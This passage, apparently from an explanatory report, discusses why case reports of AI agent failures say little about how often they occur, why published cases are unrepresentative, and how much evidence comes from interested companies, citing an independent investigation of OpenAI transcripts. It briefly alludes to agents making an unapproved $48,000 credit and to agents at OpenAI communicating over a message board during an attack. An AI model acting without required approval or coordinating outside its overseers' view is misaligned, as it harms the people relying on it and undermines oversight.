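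Case reports can't show how often such failures happen, because they don't count the runs that went well. Suppose an accounts department's agent credits the wrong supplier with $48,000. An investigation could establish that the agent misread an email and that nobody had to approve the credit. Those findings would be the same whether the error happens once in 100 disputes, in which case the department should restore approvals immediately, or once in a million, in which case approvals might cost more than they save.

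The published cases are not a representative sample either. People are likely to notice a missing database or a multibillion-dollar theft, but they may never notice an outdated exchange rate in a message to executives. Companies can also keep quiet about failures that affect only themselves. Outsiders might never have heard of the message board if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems.

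Most of the detailed evidence also comes from companies with a stake in how others see the events. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is a partial exception. They took no payment from OpenAI and analyzed more than a thousand transcripts, but they had only six days on its premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They focused on the week of the attack and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so OpenAI's account is still the main evidence on how the behavior developed and why staff let the tests continue.
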